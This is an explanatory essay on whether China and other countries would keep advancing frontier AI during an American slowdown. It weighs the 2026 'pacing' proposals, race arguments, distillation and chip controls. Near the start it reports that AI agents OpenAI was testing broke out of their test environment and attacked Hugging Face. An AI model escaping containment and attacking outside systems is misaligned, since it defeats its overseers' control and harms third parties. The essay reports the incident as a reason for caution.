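# Would AI development continue in other countries if the United States slowed down?

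## The question and what frontier AI development requires

A handful of companies, most of them American, build the most capable AI systems. During 2026, several of their leaders proposed slowing down, and the most common reply was that other countries, especially China, would continue anyway. If those countries continued at full speed, an American slowdown would give up the United States' lead and gain the world little extra time. The more other countries' progress depends on American progress, the more time a slowdown would gain and the less of that lead it would give up.

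In this debate, "frontier" means the highest level of general AI capability that anyone has reached so far. A frontier developer is a company working at that level, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

### The dispute of September 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They added that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. In the same month, without anyone asking them to, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

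On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave that attack as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed "pacing", which means limiting how fast capability grows so that safety work can keep up, without stopping training. It set out three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-level access, a step Anthropic took at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something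 going seriously wrong.

Rivals agreed surprisingly quickly. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed towards the right path.

President Donald Trump responded on 13 September, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted a need for some guardrails, but not if they weakened the American edge over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the top Democrat in the House, wanted action to slow the pace. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science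 and technology, told the chief executives that they could slow down on their own if they meant it. On 15 September Johnson went further and ruled out a moratorium, again because of China.

On 14 September the Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). There were some grounds for this suspicion, because Amodei had also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and for action against unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted a Chinese telecom analyst, Ma Jihua, who predicted that no company would really slow down and said that each wanted the others to.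 A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, warned against "fear-mongering" and called for open and inclusive development.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build that model's successors. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, recommended a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

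### What a frontier model takes

Building a frontier model takes chips, algorithms, data and researchers. The chips supply compute, the computing power developers use to train, test and run models. Anthropic, writing about American and Chinese prospects for 2028, calls compute the most important ingredient. Anthropic campaigns for chip export controls, so it has a stake in that ranking, but nobody in this debate doubts that compute is very important.

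Algorithms determine how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Researchers often speak of effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that doubles both its computing power and its algorithmic efficiency has four times the effective compute. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a rough guess that about half of AI progress over the preceding five years came from software, which it defines to include better data as well as better algorithms.

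A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training begins with pretraining, in which a computer has the model predict each next fragment of an enormous quantity of text and slightly adjusts the parameters after each error to improve later predictions. Over trillions of predictions, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help it predict what comes next. Amodei said in 2024 that pretraining could take months and use tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*.

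In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In an early and still common version, the graders are people who compare the model's answers. Grading is cheaper in programming and mathematics, where a computer can run the code against tests or check the final answer, and so can grade millions of attempts without human help. Developers also buy or build "environments", which are simulated workplaces, each with tasks and a way of scoring them. Data for a frontier model therefore includes a growing stock of specialised exercises as well as text from the internet, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that frontier developers pay a premium for the newest exercises.

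Most research compute, however, goes to experiments, not to the training runs that produce a finished model. A company cannot repeat a run of several months each time someone has an idea, so researchers first test ideas on small models. They might try a different mixture of data or a change in how the model handles long documents. Theory is a poor guide to what will work, and many ideas fail. Some that help a small model do nothing for a large one, so the promising ones need further trials at several sizes and in combination with each other. This is consistent with Amodei's remark in the same 2024 interview that much progress came from dull technical detail and less from conceptual leaps. A competitor who learns which ideas worked can skip the failed experiments.

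Researchers decide which experiments to run. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, divides AI research into software engineering (writing the code for experiments and training runs) and "research taste" (judging what is worth trying). AI models now do much of the engineering and some of the judging. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains much weaker at choosing goals. That weakness may not last. IFP cites a project on an open AI safety problem in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent in five to seven days, while two human researchers improved it by 23 per cent in a similar amount of time.

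The best existing model is becoming an input to the next one. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems use their own improvements to build better successors. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A developer with the best models may therefore also do research faster than its competitors, unless a rule stops it from using them.

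### Kinds of slowdown

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in how fast AI capability grows, compared with the speed developers would otherwise have reached. It doesn't include a halt unless one is specified. IFP points out that because AI research is accelerating, an industry that slowed down might still improve its models much faster than the industry does today.

Governments could limit the compute used for research. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, sets out the most detailed scheme. Each frontier company would spend at least 70 per cent of its compute on serving outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research. This would discourage them from passing off capability research as safety research,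 because their competitors would get the results. Such a cut slows progress by less than the percentages suggest, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. If the multiple is ten, a developer that trains its next model with half the planned compute falls short by about 0.3 of a step (the logarithm of 2 to base 10), rather than half a step.

A different rule would limit the use of AI to do AI research. Amodei's waiting period is one version, and AI Futures Project suggests a longer one, under which companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for this research. In the group's modelling, this rule slows progress less than compute limits do while models are relatively weak and more once they are strong, which is when the group most wants a slowdown. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much have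 little reason to oppose the rule, since they would expect it to change little.

Longer testing before release may not slow capability gains at all, because a company can withhold a finished model from the public for six months while using it internally to build the next one. ChinaTalk therefore does not count release delays as pacing, though it says American regulation seems to be heading towards them. Release delays still matter for other countries, because foreign developers cannot query or imitate a model that nobody outside the company can access.

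A full national halt would stop all work on raising frontier capability, including work on models that companies do not release. AI Futures Project would enforce one by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers with existing models, and regards it as a stopgap until subtler rules are ready. Some progress would still continue, because people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Amodei rejects a halt. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he also prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute in his second essay. A regulator would block a model that crossed a threshold without a matching improvement in safety.

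These differences matter in the September exchange because Johnson objected to a moratorium, which is a halt, while Amodei had proposed something milder. Even if a halt would give China the lead, that would not show what a nine-month rule or a compute limit would do.

### What "it would continue elsewhere" can mean

Call the country or company at the frontier the leader, and one that is behind it a follower. The claim that AI development would continue without the leader covers at least four predictions:

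1. Followers keep their present speed.
2. Followers continue, but more slowly than now.
3. Followers reach the capability that the leader would have reached, but years later.
4. Followers overtake the leader.

ChinaTalk describes a common intuition that China would continue at about the same rate until it took the lead. This combines the first and fourth predictions, but a person could accept one without the other.

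AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by roughly four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If China now advances about as fast as the United States does, it would close the gap in four to eight months at its present speed. Taking a year implies that it would move at between one third and two thirds of that speed, presumably because it would have no new American models and methods to learn from. The group therefore expects development in China to continue, but more slowly. It also expects China to pull ahead if the halt lasted much beyond a year, though the United States could speed up again before then.

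Developers abroad may not overtake the United States even if they continue at full speed. If a leader with a six-month lead works at half speed for six months while the follower continues at full speed, the lead shrinks to three months. The length and depth of the slowdown matter as much as what the follower does.

### Developing AI and using it

A country can use AI widely without being able to build a frontier model. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay predicting that AI will transform economies over decades, distinguishes AI methods, the applications built on them, and the adoption of those applications, and argues that each moves on its own timescale. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly distinguishes compute, models and applications. It argues that China could trail by a year or two in models and still come out ahead by putting weaker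 models into robots, drones and factories sooner.

Much of the evidence that AI spreads quickly concerns only the use of existing models. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites figures from Fortune showing that Chinese open models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in 2025, and that several of them can handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks that one measurement firm tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. These models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. A firm that does so needs enough chips to run a finished model, but it doesn't need the experiments, training runs or researchers that went into making it. Its success shows how far existing capability has spread, but download counts provide almost no evidence about whether the firm's country could produce the next advance.

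AI development can slow while AI use grows. A rule that made American companies use 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers would slow the development of new models but leave more computing power for people who want to use existing ones. If automated research proves dangerous, IFP favours shifting chips and talent from the riskiest research to spreading existing AI.

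## The view that other countries would carry on and overtake

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has given the short version of this view: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Several assumptions lie between the prediction about China and the conclusion about the United States. Written out, the argument is:

1. Advanced AI gives the country that has it a large economic and military advantage.
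2. More than one country knows this and has the means to act on it.
3. The methods for building advanced AI are widely known, so those countries can continue without the leader.
4. No country can trust a rival to slow down, or check whether it has.
5. Therefore, if the leader slows down, the lead passes to a rival and the world gets the technology anyway.

### Why coming second might be dangerous

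In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch make the economic case for this view in reply to the 2023 open letter that asked developers to pause work on the largest models for six months. They worry that if China were first to develop economically transformative AI, the gap between Chinese and American national income could widen exponentially. To show that income also matters in war, they cite the economic historian Mark Harrison's account of the Second World War, in which Germany and Japan began with superior forces but lost to countries that could replace losses and absorb mistakes.

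AI may also change the military balance more directly. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a new capability for targeting or for finding software flaws could be deployed within weeks. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it.

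Amodei also raises a safety concern, which may be the best point in the argument's favour. *The Race to What?*, by Bauschard (2026), quotes his warning that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would run the risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If so, a slowdown might not make the world safer, because less careful developers would reach dangerous capabilities first. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a 2025 model from China's DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

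Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says a step is missing from the argument that a Chinese lead in AI would mean Chinese dominance. To turn a high benchmark score into drones, a country still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the military units. A lead matters in war when it gives one side a specific ability that the other cannot counter, and when it lasts long enough to use. Some leads in AI would surely meet that test, but it is much less clear whether a few months' lead in general capability would.

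### Whether rivals could and would continue

In practice, "other countries" means China. Anthropic calls it the only country besides the United States with well-resourced, talented developers pursuing frontier AI, and says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. China's motive is also fairly clear. NDTV Profit reports that Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance".

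It is harder to say whether China could keep up its speed without American models to follow. People who think it could mostly point to how close China already is to the United States. In May 2026 David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", said that "the real issue is not what the American labs do", because Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within about six months (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*). By June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, the main disagreement in AI security was over how quickly China was catching up, not whether it was.

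The small gap between Chinese and American models could reflect Chinese developers' own ability or their copying of American work. Anthropic credits these developers with real talent but says they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in export controls and by distilling American models. To the extent that Anthropic is right about distillation, China's speed depends partly on America's, which weakens the premise that rivals can continue without the leader.

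The premise about trust depends on AI research being hard to observe. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the problem with arms control. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests, which other countries could not reliably detect from a distance. The later SALT agreements capped missiles, which satellites can count. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering everyday questions. Amodei shares much of this worry. According to Kumari, he thinks a broad agreement to limit the rate of progress would create an enormous incentive to cheat. He wants any deal with China either to have strong verification or to be narrow enough that cheating would not bring a decisive military advantage.

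The New Indian Express also describes a mathematical model of this problem from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Two countries each choose whether to race or pause. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and how sure they are that the prize exists. For some values of these factors, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, which is the outcome Bessent fears. In the model, the laggard stops racing only when it comes to expect greater harm from a catastrophe, and cutting its supply of chips does not make it stop.

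### Whether any slowdown forfeits the lead

The strongest version of this view is that the United States must not slow down at all. Sacks said on 8 June, "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China" (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). Bessent said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter" (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that Amodei's safeguards would hold back American open-weight models, a field in which China already leads.

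Some of these remarks had other targets. Sacks was arguing against an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Bessent seems to have had local opponents of data centres in mind. Trump has conceded that some guardrails are possible. In September, Sacks replied to the companies that they were free to slow down on their own. That is hard to reconcile with "every month counts", because a voluntary delay would lose as much time as a regulatory delay of the same length.

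Taken literally, the strong version does not follow from the numbered premises, because a leader can give up part of its lead and still be ahead. The conclusion that it would lose the lead entirely requires a further assumption.

One possible reason other countries would overtake the United States is that leads compound. If the best models speed up the research that produces the next ones, a country that falls behind briefly may never recover. Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute turns into an advantage in algorithms, and then a durable lead. But compounding favours whoever is ahead, and after a short slowdown that could still be the United States.

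Prasad and Welch give a different reason, that even a temporary loss of the lead could be dangerous. They think AI is less like a marathon, where only the order at the finish matters, than like the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. That race had no finish, and each side feared being weaker at any moment. If China drew level and did not expect to stay there, its leaders might decide to move against Taiwan while they could. This is a good reason not to lose the lead, but it does not rule out giving up part of it. Bauschard points out that an overwhelming American lead might create the same pressure, by making Beijing think its chance to act was running out.

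Uncertainty about the size of the lead supports the strong version better. Nobody outside China knows exactly what unreleased models its developers have, and Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that they may well have very good ones. If the lead could be anything from two to nine months, a government that plans a three-month slowdown might lose it without noticing. A sensible government would keep a safety margin, and its size would depend on how well anyone can measure the lead.

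### Slowing by up to the length of the lead

Amodei's version of this view allows a limited slowdown. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian countries. In his view, if US companies slow by more than that lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

He has held some form of this idea since at least February 2025, when he told ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead might spend six months of that lead making its systems safe. In the same interview he called the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down "absolutely correct". His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, was closer to the strong version. Quartz interpreted the essay as arguing that the prize is too valuable to trust anyone in the race to slow down.

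If the follower keeps its speed, each month of delay shortens the leader's lead by a month, so the leader stays ahead only while the delay is shorter than the lead. With the two-year lead in Amodei's 2025 example, a six-month delay would leave 18 months. With the six to nine months that Sacks cites, it would leave zero to three. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain is longer than the lead Sacks cites, so Amodei's plan needs a longer lead, an agreement that includes China, or a follower that slows down when the leader does.

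This explains why Amodei wants to slow American companies while holding back Chinese ones. By Kumari's account, he would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop smuggling and remote access to data centres, and guard models against theft. He expects these measures to widen America's lead over the next three to five years. Anthropic suggests that tighter chip controls and action against distillation might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Using all of that lead would just about cover the year or two that Amodei wants. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei answers the China objection briefly in his second essay, saying that America has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

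Qian, who studies Chinese AI regulation, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. If a longer lead is always better, the United States will never reach a point where it should use its lead to slow down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, objects to measuring the lead in months, because the more important American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China.

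### Who gains from each position

Companies that argue for a slowdown have money at stake. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A shared limit on the pace of development would tend to protect whoever is ahead, and measures against distillation and chip smuggling would weaken Chinese competitors that sell cheaper models. WYSO reports that Sacks alleges another motive, which is that AI companies could face enormous product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack.

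Companies that argue against a slowdown have a more obvious interest, since limits would reduce their sales, and the Chinese threat is a convenient reason to oppose rules they would dislike anyway. These motives are a reason to give more weight to evidence outsiders can check, such as test scores and chip counts, than to a company's claims about its rivals, though they don't show that either side is wrong.

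### The claim that someone will build it anyway

A more general argument, which does not depend on China, is that somebody will build AI because people everywhere want the wealth and power it promises and researchers everywhere draw on the same science. On this view, only who builds it and when are open. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that machines able to replace human workers entirely are inevitable because they will be so useful, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten them or wait for others to do so. Drago points out in *Technocalvinism* that the three also have a commercial interest, since they were writing for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Drago replies that societies can still influence which technologies come first.

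The best evidence for inevitability comes from research on simultaneous invention. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, and the psychologist Dean Simonton later combined their list with others to cover 1,546 cases. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once a culture has the necessary parts and a use for the result, someone will put the parts together. Robert Merton went further in 1961 and argued that multiple discovery is the normal case in science, and that many discoveries seem to have a single author only because other researchers gave up when they learned that someone had beaten them. The legal scholar Mark Lemley applied the argument to patent law in "The Myth of the Sole Inventor" (2012), which found that two or more teams had independently produced almost all major inventions at about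 the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Kelly (2010) takes the pattern as a sign that individual inventors are close to interchangeable.

Even if individual inventors are replaceable, countries may not be. Most of the famous pairs who made the same discovery independently worked from the same ideas or tools. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both reached the idea of natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population. Charles Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, soon after dynamos had made large electric currents affordable. Because such people shared papers, tools and problems, their near-simultaneous discoveries do not show what one group would do without the other. An American slowdown would shrink the supply of new results that the United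 States and other countries now draw on.

Truly isolated societies are rare, and the best-known example is the Americas before Columbus. People there developed farming, cities and writing without help from Eurasia, which suggests that some inventions tend to recur. But writing appeared in Mesoamerica more than two thousand years after it did in Mesopotamia, and nobody in the Americas smelted iron before Europeans arrived. The two regions differed in many ways besides isolation, and China would be far less isolated, so the comparison shows only that delays can be very long.

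The lists also include only discoveries that had several discoverers, so they can't show how many had only one, or how many possible discoveries nobody made. Suppose each discovery within reach gets an average of one independent finder per decade. If the finders arrive at random, the Poisson distribution (the standard formula for counts of independent chance events) gives the share of discoveries with k finders as e^(−m) × m^k / k!, where m is the average. With m = 1, about 26 per cent of the discoveries have two or more finders after ten years, enough to make a long list, but 37 per cent have none. If half the searchers stop, m falls to 0.5 and the share with no finder rises to 61 per cent. The discoveries would all still come eventually, but the average wait would double from ten years to twenty. Supporters of pacing want a delay, and a long one is possible even if the discoveries are inevitable.

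### Which premises evidence can test

Much of the argument concerns questions of fact. Researchers can measure the American lead by giving American and Chinese models the same tasks. They can also examine whether the methods are widely known and whether China could keep up its pace on its own. This involves studying where techniques began, how quickly they spread, what Chinese developers gain from American models, and who has the chips and the researchers. The history of earlier technologies shows how fast followers caught up and what they did when a leader held back.

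Other premises can only be partly tested. Engineers can build tools for checking compliance and then try to fool them, but no experiment will show whether the United States and China would keep a promise. Past technologies give some idea of the advantage of being first, though none of them could do its own research. How much of a lead the United States should risk is a value judgement that better measurements of the gap will not settle.

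## The view that followers would slow when the leader slows

People who hold the opposing view agree that Chinese companies would keep building AI during an American slowdown. But they doubt those companies could keep up their present speed, because they think much of it comes from following a leader. If so, Chinese companies would have less to follow when the leader slowed, and each month of American delay would shorten the American lead by less than a month.

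### How a leader pulls followers along

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who can keep pace with far less effort by riding close behind another, where there is less wind. It calls this "drafting" because distillation is only one of the ways followers benefit.

Just knowing that something can be done helps a lot. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, said at a Beijing summit in January 2026 that once somebody has shown that a method such as pretraining works, Chinese teams are confident of mastering it within months (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). But he said they don't know where to start if someone asks them to explore long-term memory or continual learning, which nobody has yet shown how to do.

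Followers also save money by waiting. ChinaTalk imagines two identical developers, one of which waits a few months and buys the same training exercises for a tenth of the price. It gets the same results and can spend the savings on something else. Methods leak through blog posts, conversation and theft. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* adds that a competitor can learn a lot just by talking to a model or by hiring the people who built it. American companies also sell access to their models, and several researchers estimate that China would be about twice as far behind if it could not train on the models' outputs.

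The argument works even if China's progress depends only partly on America's. Suppose that half of China's speed depends on America's, and that American companies with a six-month lead work at half speed for a year. The American companies would make six months of progress. If China kept working at full speed, it would make twelve months of progress and catch up. But because half its speed depends on America's, it would make only nine, and the United States would still be three months ahead.

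That calculation treats China's dependence as fixed, but it would probably fall as the gap closed. When American companies slowed down, a Chinese company six months behind would still have six months of their work to learn from. As it caught up, less of that work would be left, and eventually it would have to rely mostly on its own research. It would then overtake the American companies only if it could advance faster alone than they were advancing during the slowdown. This makes a mild slowdown much safer for the leader than a halt.

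### How strongly people hold it

The argument predates the 2026 dispute. In 2023, Toner, Xiao and Ding argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that China's work on large language models would probably slow if innovation slowed elsewhere. They wrote that Chinese developers relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting foreign research. Chinese researchers had told them that China's models were at least two or three years behind.

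The gap between the United States and China is now six or seven months. If it was two and a half years in mid-2023, China has since covered about five and a half years of American progress in three and a half years. A country that depends on the leader could still have done this, because following is easier than discovering. But such fast progress is evidence against the article's claim that Americans need not fear an imminent Chinese surge.

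In an October 2026 article republished by Hindustan Times, The Economist compares China to a water-skier behind an American speedboat, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The magazine accepts that much of China's progress is homegrown, and concludes only that China "might not overtake even a slowing towboat". This is a weaker claim than the comparison taken literally, which would mean that no American slowdown could give China the lead.

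80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, says that China is keeping up but "couldn't do that without American help". Much of the help it describes is American chips, which Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent in data centres abroad. China's dependence on these chips gives Washington a way to slow it down, but a slowdown in American research would not by itself reduce the supply. If American companies bought fewer chips as a result, Chinese companies might even find it easier to get them.

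ChinaTalk itself draws a more moderate conclusion. It expects limits on American research to use up part of the lead but probably not all of it, and thinks this strengthens the case for regulating without first reaching an agreement with China. *America First*, an August 2026 newsletter post, goes further, arguing that if Chinese progress is tied to American progress, slowing American models might slow the whole world without a treaty. It also points out that some people make two claims that are hard to reconcile, that Chinese developers copy American models and that these developers would overtake American ones if those models stopped improving. The post describes its own argument as speculation and calls for measurements of how much of each foreign model derives from American ones.

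In a 2025 essay in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defends a weaker claim, that current safety bills would barely reduce the American lead even if followers didn't slow down. These bills, such as California's SB 53, mainly require companies to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. Alexander estimates that they and the likely next round of rules would add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training a model. At 2 per cent, an American model that would have used ten times as much compute as China's best would use about 9.8 times as much. He estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute amounts to a lead of one to two years, so if progress depends on the logarithm of compute, the rules would shorten that lead by three to six days.

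Alexander adds that such rules might help the United States, for example by making companies protect their models better against Chinese spies. This is a good answer to people who oppose any regulation because of China, but it does not justify pacing, which would delay the United States by far more than a few days.

### Electricity, data, customers and adoption

China might not slow down much if it has other strengths that could replace what it learns from America. Qian calls the usual list of such strengths the "but China" bundle, and argues that people who rely on it often mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. Apart from researchers, the main items are electricity, data, commercial success and widespread adoption.

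AI uses a lot of electricity, and China generates about twice as much as the United States. Qian replies that industry takes almost two thirds of China's consumption, that China generates less per person, and that power is useless for AI without advanced chips and memory, which China lacks. The point about chips is the strongest. Generation per person matters little, because data centres need only a small share of a country's supply and a government can decide who gets it.

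Cheap power helps China run less efficient chips, as Qian accepts, and would help more if China could make enough of them. The AI Futures Project agreed in 2025 that energy would not decide the outcome in 2027 or 2028, but thought China's position would be better in the 2030s.

Qian disputes the claim that China's surveillance system and its access to both Chinese and foreign websites give its developers more data to train on. Qian argues that developers in both countries pretrain on largely the same internet, of which only about 1.1 per cent is in Chinese. Apps such as WeChat block outside crawlers, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data with each other.

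Raw text also matters less than it used to. Qian cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute fell from 67 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent in late 2026. The share for later stages of training, which need specialised exercises, rose from about 5 to 55 per cent. China's industry for making these exercises is still young.

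This seems right for now, though a company can still train on data from its own app, and Tencent both owns WeChat and builds models. Heavy use of AI may produce some of the specialised data that China lacks. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says Chinese users are in effect testing products in real time and at scale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S.-China AI gap has closed* (2026). If progress comes to depend on robots, data from Chinese factories could be valuable too.

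Qian's bundle also includes commercial success. The Los Angeles Times reported in May that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. But cheap models can attract heavy use without earning much. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

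Income matters at the frontier because it pays for chips and experiments. It matters less to a company that has another business, such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The Chinese state also helps. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) mentions an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups. RAND expected China to remain at least a close second.

More than 600 million people in China were using generative AI by December 2025, according to a government-controlled body cited by the Los Angeles Times. That is about 43 per cent of China's 1.4 billion people, and a country with that many users can still trail others in the share of people who use AI. The Wire China's *Chinese AI Makes Its Sales Pitch* (2026) found significantly lower adoption rates in China than in the United States and other major markets.

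Beijing wants to put AI into almost every part of the economy, but here too results lag behind plans. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected the plans to fall short because venture capital had dried up. MERICS's *China's next five-year bet* warns that local governments short of cash are joining the effort, and argues that output per worker would be a better measure of success than the number of robots installed. Surveys find the Chinese public far keener on AI than Americans are, with more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents seeing more benefit than harm. Qian, in *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*, traces this partly to the mass layoffs of the 1990s, which taught people that adapting was the only acceptable response to disruption. Such enthusiasm may not last if AI takes many jobs.

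Doubts about adoption are least convincing for factories. A commentary from Harvard's Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia argues that using AI in the physical world requires supportive local governments, willing investors and manufacturers ready to install robots. Having the best language model does not provide these, and China has them. This fits Astral Codex Ten's point that China could come out ahead with weaker models, but China could do that whether or not American companies slowed down. The possibility is relevant to how much the American lead is worth, and only indirectly to how fast China could advance alone.

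### Whether a follower could become a leader

Even if China depends on American work now, it might not later. Many companies have learned an industry by imitating others and then led it. When the summit's moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, Yao thought the probability was "quite high" and cited Chinese manufacturing and electric vehicles.

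The other developers were less confident. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance at 20 per cent and called even that very optimistic. Lin said that American companies invest a huge amount of compute in next-generation research, while Alibaba's team used most of its compute to meet existing commitments. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, had told the same summit that the gap with America might still be widening. Yao's optimism depended on China getting better chipmaking machines and more people willing to take risks on unproven ideas.

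Their estimates are more credible than most because they had good reason to flatter Chinese AI in front of that audience. But nobody had asked them about an American slowdown, and a long one would presumably raise all their estimates.

Lin also wondered whether scarcity might make researchers more inventive, since people with few chips have to use them well. ChinaTalk is sceptical, because a company with more compute can run more experiments and so should find more improvements. Chinese researchers have made important discoveries about efficiency, but American companies benefit from those too. If China took the lead, American companies would find it easy to follow as long as the best Chinese models stayed open-weight.

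A follower may also turn to original work before it has caught up. In July ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not use distillation to improve its models. According to Hindustan Times, he reasoned that distillation could keep narrowing the gap but would make it hard to truly get ahead. He also acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. So at least one large Chinese company is willing to work independently, though the ground it is losing suggests that imitation had helped considerably.

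A slowdown would give other companies more reason to do their own research, because there would be less new American work to copy. Blocking their access to American models would give them even more reason. This is a problem for Amodei's plan to slow American companies while stopping distillation. Blocking distillation should itself slow China, but China's remaining progress would depend less on America's, so a later American slowdown would hold China back less.

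### Months and years

Most of the replies to these objections rely on China's shortage of chips, which would not change much during a six-month slowdown but might during a five-year one. AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that China could make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the United States enforced export controls as poorly as it did then, or in the late 2030s if it enforced them well. Alexander also accepts that strict American regulation could endanger the country's lead once China has solved its chip shortage.

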